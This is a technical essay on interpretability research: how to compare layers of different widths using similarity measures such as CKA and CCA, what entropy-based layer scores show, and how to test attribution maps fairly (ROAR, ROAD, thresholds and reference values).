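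Because of the same weighting, recoverability and mutual information can give opposite rankings. Spiridonov and colleagues calculated both measures exactly for simplified versions of four ResNet18 layers with added noise. In 6 of 16 comparisons between trained and random filters, the filters with more mutual information had lower recoverability.

Even with a suitable decoder, the same R² can mean different things on different datasets. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing each score between a floor, the R² achievable from simple inputs, and a ceiling, the R² achievable from the full input. In one experiment, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so its R² fell because the data had become less informative, not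 because the layer had.

Another option is to use the rest of the network as the decoder, which gives each layer the decoder designed for it. Cheong (2025), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Information Theory and Geometry*, did this for two small image networks, retraining the remaining layers from scratch each time. Usable information about arbitrary labels was lower in deeper layers, which Cheong describes as compression. But the decoder also shrinks with depth, so the drop could come from either the layer or the decoder. After the third layer of the larger network, only a linear map with 2,570 weights remains, and Cheong concedes that it is too weak to extract irrelevant information.

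"The same decoder" could mean several things for AlexNet's third layer and VGG-16's ninth. In the versions that Spiridonov and colleagues used, AlexNet's layer turns 1,728 numbers into 384 and VGG-16's turns 4,608 into 512, so a linear decoder has about 660,000 weights for AlexNet and 2.4 million for VGG-16. Giving both decoders the same number of weights would restrict VGG-16's more, and a hidden layer of fixed size would be generous for one network and tight for the other. If the order of the two layers changes between these choices, the change is due to the decoder. If it doesn't, the result still measures only how much of its input each layer keeps, and information about the branch and the sky may have been lost several layers earlier.

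## How can layers of different widths be compared by the geometry of their activations?

We can compare two layers without a decoder by running the same photographs through both and checking whether photographs with similar features in one layer also have similar features in the other. For example, if one layer gives two gulls similar features and a crow very different ones, we check whether the other layer does too. The layers can have different widths, because N photographs produce an N × N table of similarities however many units a layer has. AlexNet's third layer has 64,896 units and VGG-16's ninth has 401,408, but with 100 photographs each yields a 100 × 100 table.

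### Three similarity measures

Each measure below starts from the two layers' tables of features, X and Y, with one column per unit. We first subtract each column's mean.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes a weighted sum of the first layer's units and another of the second layer's, choosing the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds more pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are as many pairs as units in the narrower layer. The similarity is the average squared correlation. Directions with very little variance can make the result unstable, so SVCCA (Raghu et al., 2017) first drops them from each layer, usually keeping 99% of the variance.

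Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks, compares two layers using the same N inputs. For each layer, it calculates the dot product between the features of every pair of inputs, giving an N × N table. It then measures how much the two tables overlap, with a score of 0 for no overlap and 1 if they are identical up to scale.

The Procrustes distance rotates one layer's features to fit the other's as closely as possible and adds up the squared distances that remain. Klabunde and colleagues list it among the measures that need layers of equal width, but adding columns of zeros to the narrower layer's activation matrix removes this requirement.

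| Measure | Formula | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖² / p | Any invertible linear map |
| SVCCA | The same, after dropping weak directions | Rotation and uniform scaling; other invertible linear maps only if the same directions survive the cut |
| Linear CKA | ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) | Rotation and uniform scaling |
| Procrustes | ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 × (sum of the singular values of XᵀY) | Rotation; also uniform scaling if we first scale both tables to the same size |

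Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries, and p is the width of the narrower layer. Q_X and Q_Y are versions of X and Y whose columns are uncorrelated and have length 1.

### CKA by hand

Four inputs are enough to calculate CKA by hand. Each input is a picture of two pixels, each black (−1) or white (1). One layer copies both pixels, (x₁, x₂), and another adds them, x₁ + x₂. Each cell below gives the dot product of two pictures' features, first in the copying layer and then in the adding layer.

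| | Black, black | Black, white | White, black | White, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, black | 2 and 4 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | −2 and −4 |
| Black, white | 0 and 0 | 2 and 0 | −2 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| White, black | 0 and 0 | −2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| White, white | −2 and −4 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 4 |

We find the overlap by multiplying the two tables cell by cell and adding up the results, which gives 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 32. The copying layer's table has size √32 ≈ 5.66, and the adding layer's has size √64 = 8. CKA is therefore 32 / (5.66 × 8), or about 0.71.

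These are the results for other pairs of layers, using the same four pictures. The Procrustes distances are computed after scaling each table to size 1, so 0 is a perfect match and 2 means no overlap.

| Layers compared | CCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂) and (3x₁, x₂) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| (x₁, x₂) and (10x₁, x₂) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| (x₁, x₂) and x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
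| x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | 0 | 0 | 2 |

CCA gives the copying and adding layers a perfect score because the copying layer's units predict the adding layer's single unit exactly. CKA scores (10x₁, x₂) and x₁ + x₂ about the same against the copying layer, although only x₁ + x₂ has lost a dimension.

### Why CCA fails for wide layers

Applying an invertible linear map to a layer's activations doesn't change its CCA similarity to other layers. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with this property gives two layers the same similarity to any third layer when both have at least as many units as there are test inputs.

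The proof takes two layers with p units each and n inputs whose features are linearly independent in both, and constructs an invertible matrix that turns one layer into the other. If p is larger than n, we add p − n rows to X and to Y to get square, invertible tables X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and XA = Y. The measure has to give X and XA the same score, so it gives X and Y the same score. Suppose two photographs have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one layer and (2, 1) and (5, 3) in another. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (5, 3) turns the first layer into the second, even though the photographs' feature vectors are at right angles in the first layer and point in nearly the same direction in the second.

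CKA avoids this problem. Its formula is similar to CCA's but weights each pair of directions in proportion to its variance in both layers, so directions in which the inputs hardly vary have little effect on the score.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten small convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with at most 15.1% for SVCCA and about 11% for guessing. CKA's advantage did not carry over to Transformers, where every measure did much better than chance. On features taken after the skip connection, CCA was correct 95.2% of the time and linear CKA 73.6%. That test used 75,804 tokens, far more than any layer has units, which favors CCA.

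CKA also matched layers between architectures. When Kornblith and colleagues compared a shallow network with a deeper one, the deeper network's extra layers seemed to fit between the shallow network's layers. This suggests a way to pair layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, although different architectures have no known correct match to check against. In one very deep network, more than half the layers were very similar to the last layer. Classifiers trained on each layer supported this result, as their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

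### When CKA and behaviour come apart

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, show that CKA can collapse while a network's behaviour stays the same. They shift the features of some inputs by the same vector and leave the rest, a set S, in place. The next layer ignores the shift if its weights are at right angles to it. But as the shift grows, CKA between the original and the shifted layer approaches

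ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (average of ‖x‖²) × √d

where ρ is the share of inputs in S and d is the effective number of directions in which the features vary. The formula also covers moving a single input, because CKA subtracts the mean, so moving one input is equivalent to moving all the others the opposite way. With 10,000 inputs, d = 100 and an input of typical length, the limit is about 10/9,999, or 0.001.

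Davari and colleagues also tried this on a network trained on CIFAR-10. They moved the features of one class without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell towards zero, although a linear classifier could still classify both the original and the moved features with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's features also lowered CKA drastically, but they had to be moved much farther.

They then retrained the network to produce CKA scores of their choice. Its accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% after they made all its layers score as similar, and 85.4% after they made the layers score as different as possible. They could also make the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a sword while keeping accuracy above 85%. In the network whose layers all scored as similar, part of one class had moved far from everything else, much as in the theorem.

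These edits were deliberate, and Davari and colleagues accept that such edits won't arise in many applications. But they cite Nguyen and colleagues (2022), who traced large blocks of similar layers in ordinary networks to a few dominant inputs. A researcher who finds such a block should check whether it remains after those inputs are removed.

CKA can also stay high after an important change to a layer. Davari and colleagues cite a study by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) in which CKA hardly responded to the removal of low-variance directions from a layer, even when a probe's accuracy fell significantly. The same happens if we delete the second unit of the layer (10x₁, x₂). CKA between the old and new versions is 0.99995, yet no probe can recover the second pixel from the new one. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that CKA depends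 on the square of a direction's variance, while a similarity score closely related to Procrustes depends on the variance itself. In the example, that score falls to 0.995, a drop a hundred times as large as CKA's but still easy to overlook.

Noise has the opposite effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two layers that are identical except that one has many extra units carrying strong random noise. Their CKA is at most roughly √(k/N), where k is the number of directions the original layer uses and N is the number of inputs. With k = 10 and N = 10,000, this bound is about 0.03, even if later layers ignore the noisy units.

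### Wide layers and few inputs

Ordinary CKA is also biased upwards when layers have many units and the test has few inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two tables of unrelated random numbers, which we can write as

CKA ≈ √(p₁ / (p₁ + N + 1)) × √(p₂ / (p₂ + N + 1))

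where p₁ and p₂ are the two widths. For layers as wide as AlexNet's third and VGG-16's ninth, 10,000 random inputs would give a CKA of about 0.92. Real activations vary in far fewer directions than a layer has units, so the bias is usually smaller. But width alone can still affect which layer looks most similar.

The bias comes from the diagonal of the N × N tables, which contains each input's dot product with itself. These numbers are always positive and grow with width, so two wide layers look similar there even if nothing else matches. A debiased version of CKA leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the averages accordingly. Murphy and colleagues compared a random table of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 units. By their formula, ordinary CKA should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range, but debiased CKA stayed near zero.

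They also compared image networks with brain scans of people looking at 720 pictures. Shuffling the scans so that they no longer matched the pictures barely lowered ordinary CKA, whereas debiased CKA was positive only for the correct order. Repeating a comparison with shuffled inputs is an easy check, and a score that stays about as high after shuffling has little to do with the pictures. Sample size also affects how stable the scores are. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA became stable at about 10,000 ImageNet pictures, while a variant that emphasises small distances needed 30,000.

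### Tests with known differences

Researchers can choose between similarity measures by testing them on networks with known differences. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, ran 24 measures through six such tests, using 14 architectures for images, language and graphs:

- Two tests use networks that differ only in their random seed. They check whether less similar features go with larger differences in accuracy or in individual predictions.
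- Three tests use groups of networks trained on different data. One group might learn from random labels, from pictures with a shortcut to the answer, or from altered inputs. A good measure should rate networks from the same group as more similar.
- The last test checks whether similarity falls as two layers of one network get further apart.

The table shows some results for BERT on film reviews and ResNet-18 on photographs. The first and last columns are correlations. In the shortcut column, 1 means the measure separated the groups perfectly. Jaccard similarity is the share of an input's nearest neighbours that the two layers have in common.

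| Measure | Prediction differences (BERT, ResNet-18) | Shortcuts (BERT, ResNet-18) | Distance between layers (BERT, ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 0.47, 0.21 | 0.36, 0.55 | 0.64, 0.20 |
| Linear CKA | 0.48, 0.30 | 0.38, 1.00 | 0.96, 0.87 |
| Procrustes | 0.40, 0.24 | 0.43, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.55 |
| Jaccard | 0.54, 0.36 | 0.64, 1.00 | 0.96, 0.55 |

No measure did best everywhere. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, while Jaccard similarity did best for images. Small choices also mattered. Two versions of Procrustes differ only in whether they first scale both tables to the same overall size. In BERT, the version without scaling was much better at recognising networks trained on random labels (0.86 versus 0.49), so the overall size of the features, which CKA ignores, held useful information.

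*From Layers to Networks* (2026) used the same benchmark to test new measures and called performance "very task-dependent". In its results, CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy or predictions ranged from −0.20 to 0.52. The benchmark compares each network only with others of the same architecture, and five of its six tests use only the last hidden layer. A high score on it therefore doesn't show that a measure can compare the middle layers of AlexNet and VGG-16.

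### Do the measures agree across architectures?

Recent comparisons suggest that the measures agree on large differences and disagree on smaller ones. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026), CKA, Procrustes and a method that correlates distances between inputs ranked 27 sets of features similarly. Much of this agreement came from the gap between trained models and simple controls, and the rankings differed substantially without the controls. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* found that measures with different invariances put three pairs of image architectures in different orders, and notes that there is no true order to check them against.

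Some of the disagreement follows from how the measures are defined. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that stretching all distances without changing their order can push CKA close to zero, even though every input keeps the same nearest neighbours. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that a CKA near 1 guarantees a close Procrustes match and that a linear map can predict one layer from the other. But CKA can be near zero even when the linear prediction is perfect. A high debiased CKA between AlexNet and VGG-16 would therefore be good evidence of similarity, but a low one could have many causes.

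### Similarity and the amount retained

The two-pixel layers also show that similarity doesn't measure how much of a photograph a layer retains. The layers x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each keep one of two dimensions, yet the CKA between them is 0. Two layers that both compute x₁ + x₂ have a CKA of 1, and so do two that both copy the picture. Comparing each layer with the original pixels doesn't measure retention either, because (10x₁, x₂) keeps both dimensions and x₁ + x₂ keeps only one, yet both have a CKA of 0.71 with the pixels.

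Trained networks can show the same discrepancy. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) examines models that predict the properties of materials. Two models with the same type of architecture had a CKA above 0.8 in their final layers, while a transformer scored below 0.4 against models of that type. Yet linear probes could read similar information from both architectures. The low CKA reflected a difference in how the models organised this information, but it could easily be mistaken for a difference in which information they encoded.

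### Scores for a single layer

To say which of two layers has more of something, we need a score for each. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean and colleagues use matrix-based entropy, which measures how evenly a set of feature vectors spreads over different directions. The vectors can be the tokens of one prompt ("prompt entropy") or the averages of many prompts ("dataset entropy"). Let Z be the table of vectors, λᵢ the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, and pᵢ each eigenvalue's share of their total. Then

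S_α(Z) = (1/(1 − α)) × log Σ pᵢ^α

Skean and colleagues mostly use the limit as α approaches 1, which is the ordinary entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is zero when all vectors lie along one line and highest when they spread equally in all directions.

Effective rank turns such an entropy into a number of directions by taking its exponential. Researchers use two versions. *Layer by Layer* uses the singular values of Z, which are the square roots of the λᵢ, while *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. For singular values of 2 and 1, the first version gives 1.89, and the exponential of the matrix-based entropy is 1.65. This example contradicts a theorem in *Layer by Layer*, which states that the first number can never exceed the second. The inequality is the wrong way round, because squaring the singular values makes their shares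 less equal. Effective ranks from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same version.

Although the entropy has a fixed unit, it isn't a fair measure of how much a layer retains. On the four two-pixel pictures, it is 1 bit for the copying layer and 0 for x₁ + x₂, which reflects the lost dimension. But it is only 0.47 bits for (3x₁, x₂) and 0.08 for (10x₁, x₂), though neither layer loses anything. Adding 10 to x₁ in every picture also lowers the entropy to 0.08 bits because the formula doesn't subtract the mean, even though the next layer's bias could cancel the addition.

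Skean and colleagues use it to study the quality of features instead. They tested features from every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through. This was true of Pythia and BERT, which are transformers, and of Mamba, a state-space model that processes text with a recurrent state instead of attention. Choosing the best of many layers exaggerates the gain a little, but is unlikely to explain a gain of 16%.

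The entropy curves differed more between architectures. Prompt entropy stayed high throughout BERT, dropped sharply in the middle of Pythia and was flatter in Mamba. Skean and colleagues describe Pythia's dip as compression and suggest that the middle layers filter out noise. The dip can't be a simple loss of information about the prompt, because entropy rises again in later layers. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem also implies that a transformer's layers almost surely still identify the whole prompt.

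The link between entropy and quality is also less clear than the theory in *Layer by Layer* suggests. The paper associates higher entropy with more robust features, but in Pythia-410M, layers with higher task scores tended to have lower entropy. That model has only 24 layers, and both entropy and task scores change gradually with depth, so a strong correlation between them isn't surprising.

The advantage of intermediate layers doesn't extend to most image transformers. In four of the five that Skean and colleagues tested, accuracy kept rising up to the final layers. The exception was AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch, much as a language model predicts text. It had both an entropy dip and its best features in its middle layers. Skean and colleagues conclude that training on this kind of prediction causes the pattern. That is plausible, but it rests on a single image model.

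Later work on language models partly supports the special role of intermediate layers. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) examines how feature vectors are arranged around each token, using neighbourhoods of 10 to 3,000 vectors. Intermediate layers were generally the most predictable, but with the largest neighbourhoods, some late layers of Pythia were equally or more predictable.

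Entropy is a less reliable guide to the best layer. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) finds that entropy peaks well past the middle of the model, around layer 27 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and at layer 28 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Llama's first layer also had high entropy, so the researchers had to restrict the choice to the second half of the model. Effective rank has similar limits as a measure of whole models. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) trained 108 small models and found that the effective rank of the weights that turn the last layer's features into predictions was "predictive but not deterministic" of performance.

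## What makes a test of explanation methods fair?

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for a real photograph, so researchers can't directly measure each explanation method's error. The methods also disagree widely. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers therefore rely on faithfulness tests, which check whether the pixels that a map marks as important affect the network's output. But these tests involve choices, such as the colour that replaces a removed pixel, and some of those choices change which method scores best.

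### Removing pixels and watching the output

The basic test is deletion. We replace pixels with black one after another, starting with those the explanation method scored highest, and record the network's score for the original class. A faster drop in this score indicates a better explanation. Insertion starts from a blank picture and adds the highest-scored pixels first. Researchers usually report the area under each curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

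Ancona and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with Occlusion-1 in a deletion test on a handwritten zero. Occlusion-1 blanks one pixel at a time and scores each by how much the output changes. Deleting pixels in Occlusion-1's order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, Integrated Gradients' order had changed it more. They argue that Occlusion-1 better measures the effect of a single pixel, and Integrated Gradients the combined effect of many.

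To test this systematically, they define a property called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set S of n input units, the scores add up to the change in the output when all n are set to zero:

Σ Rᵢ (over the units in S) = f(x) − f(x with S set to zero)

Occlusion-1 satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline satisfies Sensitivity-n when n is the total number of inputs. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the five methods they study satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n unless the network behaves linearly. The product f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) shows why. Removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so Sensitivity-1 requires scores of 1 and 1. But removing both also lowers the output from 1 to 0, so Sensitivity-2 requires the scores to add up to 1.

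The sensitivity-n test measures how closely the summed attributions of a set of n features correlate with the change in output when those features are removed. The correlation was computed using 100 random sets of each size per input and averaged over 1,000 inputs. Occlusion-1's correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. In a shallow sentiment classifier, which was almost linear, all the methods did about equally well. Reporting the whole curve is fairer than choosing one value of n, because that choice can determine which method scores best. But the test still sets pixels to zero, which suits methods that use zero as their baseline.

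### Retraining on damaged pictures

A photograph with thousands of blacked-out pixels is unlike anything in the network's training data. If the output falls, those pixels may have held important information, or the network may just handle unfamiliar images badly.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore occurred because the damaged pictures were unfamiliar to the first model, not because they lacked information.

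Their remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the highest-scored pixels from every training and test picture, trains a new network from scratch, and measures its accuracy. A good map should make accuracy fall sharply. They first checked this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it stayed level until 75% of the inputs were gone and the four informative ones began to disappear.

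On real photographs, gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random scores. Squaring the scores, so that pixels with strongly negative scores also counted as important, made these methods slightly better than random. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. The study involved training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, and few other groups have the computing resources to repeat it.

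ROAR tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose a classifier recognises gulls only by their beaks, and a map correctly marks the beak. A new network trained on images without beaks can learn to use the wings, so accuracy barely falls and the correct map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of network and the problem of redundant inputs, but argue that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels mattered to the original network. That seems to overstate the evidence, since the new network might need pixels that the old one ignored. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR more accurately, as an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

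### Clues in the shape of the hole

Retraining also creates a new problem. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse this with mutual information. If C is the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the altered picture, then

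I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask, and the third is the part of that information that the altered picture doesn't reveal.

In their example, the network has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and a perfect map removes exactly the object. If this leaves a black hole, the hole's position reveals the answer. The three terms are then 0, 1 and 0 bits, so the altered picture still contains 1 bit about the class. The retrained network stays accurate, and the perfect map gets the worst possible score. If the hole is invisible, the terms are 0, 1 and 1 bits, and the total is 0 bits, as it should be.

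Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD (remove and debias), makes removed pixels hard to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. They report that this makes rankings of explanation methods much more consistent between removing the most important pixels first and the least important first. ROAD also makes retraining largely unnecessary, which saves up to 99% of the computation and allows the test to use the original network.

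ROAD doesn't remove every effect of the mask's shape, however. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised 2026) compared two kinds of random mask on bird photographs. Neither kind depends on a network or explanation.

| Share of the picture removed | Accuracy after removing scattered pixels | Accuracy after removing one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
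| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A retrained network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not those in the middle of a large missing rectangle. ROAR therefore favours maps that mark compact areas. This may explain part of Hooker and colleagues' ranking, since they noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels scattered across the picture. Their random control also removed scattered pixels, so a random rectangle would have been a harder control for the compact maps.

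Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps. By the data processing inequality, blurring can't add information about the network to a map. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. They describe retraining the networks in both tests, so the ROAD result may not hold without retraining. Without any blurring, a measure of the masks' roughness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

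They conclude that a better ROAR score doesn't prove that a map contains more information about the network, and they recommend reporting the roughness of the masks alongside it. The conclusion is sound, but a map with less information isn't necessarily a worse explanation. Multiplying every score by −1 loses no information, yet it ranks the least important pixels first. Blurring does lose information, but it could make a map more useful by removing noise. The rectangles are stronger evidence that the test is unfair, because the shape of the mask changes the result even when no explanation is involved.

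### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM usually explains a network's output from the last convolutional layer, whereas Integrated Gradients goes back to the pixels. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, argue that this gives Grad-CAM an easier task, because it explains only the last part of the network. They therefore split the network in two, treat the first part as preprocessing, and apply every method to the second. They compare 11 methods this way on VGG-11 and ResNet-18, computing explanations at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer.

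Comparing the methods at the same layer nearly eliminated the differences between some of them, so part of the usual ranking reflects the layer where researchers apply each method rather than how well it works. Smoothing the maps also improved some methods considerably, including Integrated Gradients, though the gain depended on the architecture.

One test uses a 2 × 2 grid of photographs from different classes. For the class in one cell, the score is the share of positive attribution that falls in that cell. A map that puts all its positive attribution there scores 1, and a uniform map scores 0.25. In the original version of this test, an accurate map can lose points. If two cells show different breeds of dog, for example, the second dog's fur may raise the network's score for the first breed, and a map that correctly shows this is marked down.

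Rao and colleagues solve this by cutting connections. In their DiFull test, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier at the end, so the other three cannot affect its class score. They also put a second photograph of the same class in the opposite corner, to catch methods that highlight anything typical of the class whether or not the network used it. (The box test in which CID beat Grad-CAM had no such guarantee.)

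This provides only a partial known answer, because we know which cells can't matter but not which pixels matter within the remaining cell. The derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero, so plain gradients and Integrated Gradients pass automatically, even if their maps are pure noise inside the correct cell. Grad-CAM can fail because it applies the same averaged gradient at every position. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a method works, although failing reveals a real fault. Cutting the connections also makes the tested network different from the one people use. A milder version, DiPart, keeps the connections between neighbouring photographs, but no longer strictly guarantees that the other cells can't matter.

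Comparing methods at the same layer is a fair test of which method works better at that layer, but it doesn't show which layer to use. A map from the last convolutional layer must be enlarged to the size of the photograph, and each of its positions depends on a large patch of pixels, so it can't show fine detail.

### Thresholds

Another common test compares a map with an outline drawn by a person. This requires a threshold above which a pixel counts as marked. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested seven methods on a network that detects melanoma in photographs of skin. The score is the overlap between the marked area and the outlined lesion, divided by their combined area, and averaged over 500 photographs. Aksoy's remedy is to compute it at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the curve. These are the results for five of the methods:

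| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients, smoothed | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME rises from fourth place at the lowest of the three thresholds to first at the highest, which confirms that the choice of a single threshold can decide the ranking. Plain Integrated Gradients came last at all three thresholds, but its scores lie far from its own area under the curve. The abstract's claim that the threshold can alter rankings "by over 200 percentage points" is based on that difference in scores, not on a change in rank.

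The area under the curve also depends on how the scores are spread between 0 and 1. Squaring a map's scores keeps the pixels in the same order but turns a score of 0.6 into 0.36, which moves that pixel below the 0.5 threshold. LIME's constant overlap suggests that its maps had only two levels, so changing the threshold had no effect on them. Marking the same share of pixels for every method would remove this dependence, although one would then have to choose the share. The test also measures agreement with the outline of a lesion rather than with what the network used.

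### Reference values and a common protocol

Deletion and insertion tests need a reference value for missing pixels, and the choice can change the scores substantially. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) tested their constrained method on 500 photographs. Its insertion score was 0.487 with a zero reference and 0.628 when a blurred copy of each photograph was the reference for both making and scoring the maps. The unconstrained version rose from 0.682 to 0.888. It scored higher than the constrained method under both conditions, but a table that took one number from each condition would distort the gap between them.

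Zhang and McMillan therefore recompute every method's score under one protocol, with the same photographs, target classes, resolution, removal steps and reference. This makes the scores comparable within a table, but not with those in other papers. The chosen reference could also still be the wrong one.

The deletion and insertion tests can also conflict under a shared protocol. In all four combinations of dataset and network in the main comparison, Integrated Gradients had the lowest, and therefore worst, insertion score of any method. It also had the best deletion score in three of the four and the second best in the other. Both results are probably due to the method highlighting scattered pixels, because removing them damages a picture quickly, while a few of them on a blank background don't form a recognisable bird. A researcher who reports only one test can make Integrated Gradients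 look like the best method or the worst.

### High scores for the wrong reason

A fair protocol can still give a misleading map a high score. To demonstrate this, Zhang and McMillan built a method that searches directly for the map with the highest insertion score. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, it reached 0.729, compared with 0.487 for the best established method, but its maps were fragmented and noisy.

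They then gave the method an all-black picture and asked it to explain an arbitrary class. VGG-16 predicted that class in 94.7% of cases. The black picture contains no evidence for any class, but the method controls which pixels stay black and which take the reference value, so the mask can form a pattern that the network assigns to the class.

For ordinary photographs, the test was whether the network still relied on the same internal channels. Channels in a late layer were switched off one at a time, each time choosing the one that lowered the original prediction most, until the predicted probability had halved. The insertion test was then repeated with those channels off to calculate ρ, the share of the insertion score that remained. On VGG-16, ρ was 0.36 to 0.42 for established methods and 0.79 for the method optimized for the insertion score. Switching off the same number of random channels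 instead left about 99% of the score for every method. The optimized method's high insertion score therefore came largely from channels that had not supported the original prediction. Adding a constraint that keeps the activations near their original values lowered its ρ to 0.36, but also lowered its insertion score to 0.512.

This is a useful additional check, but ρ also depends on the choice of layer, the stopping point, and the use of zero to replace a channel. Replacing channels with their average instead sometimes gave values above 1. In a vision transformer, a similar check based on image patches did not distinguish the score-seeking method from two established ones. Zhang and McMillan therefore use ρ to rank methods, not to certify that a map is faithful.

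### Attribution in bits

Some of these difficulties arise because attribution scores have no natural unit. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) proposes measuring attribution in bits, by restricting how much information can pass through one layer of a trained network. If R is the layer's feature, the method replaces it with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as R. Each activation has its own λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise passes. The network's weights stay fixed while the method searches for the λ values that maximise

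I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

This objective keeps information about the class Y while discarding as much as possible about the input X, and β sets the trade-off between the two. *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images* (2023) gives the practical version. The ordinary classification loss replaces the first term. The second term becomes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(Z|R) and a fixed Gaussian Q(Z), which measures how far the first distribution is from the second.

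That average is an upper bound because it equals the mutual information between R and Z plus the divergence between the real distribution of Z and Q, and a divergence can't be negative. For a single Gaussian activation with mean 0, variance 1 and λ = 0.5, the true value is 0.5 bits and the bound is 0.64. The bound is looser when activations repeat each other. Two identical copies of this activation, each with its own noise, carry 0.79 bits in total, but their bounds add up to 1.28. A wide layer with many redundant units can therefore seem to need more information than a narrow one.

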